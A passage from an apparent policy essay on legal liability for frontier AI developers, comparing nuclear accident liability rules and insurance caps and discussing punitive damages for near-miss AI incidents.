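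The Act, as amended, sets who pays for a nuclear accident before anyone knows the cause. After a serious release of radiation, the reactor's owner cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Its insurance also covers the firms that built the reactor, so victims need not work out whether a pump or an operator was at fault. They still have to show that radiation caused their illness, which is often difficult with cancer. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeded that, every reactor owner in the country would have to contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors.

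A legislature could likewise make developers pay for damage by their own agents, however careful they had been. Hugging Face would then have to prove what the agents did and what it cost, but not that OpenAI was negligent. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to demand audits and better security. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and they have very few such records for frontier AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover altogether.

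Liability is weakest for the largest losses. The $560 million available for compensation in 1957 was 8% of the $7 billion in property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Japanese law had required 120 billion yen of cover for the Fukushima plant, about 1% of the more than 10 trillion yen in compensation that its owner, Tepco, has paid since the accident. The government had to finance much of the rest and took control of the company.

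Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would cost the developer more than it saved, even though it would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage.

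Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk they took before a catastrophe left them unable to pay. This could give them more reason to prevent one, but a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which nobody can do reliably for frontier AI. The proposal would also give companies a reason to hide the near misses that regulators most need to hear about. A legislature could reduce that incentive by keeping incident reports out of court, as aviation law does with the NTSB's reports, and by letting judges impose heavier damages on companies that failed to report.
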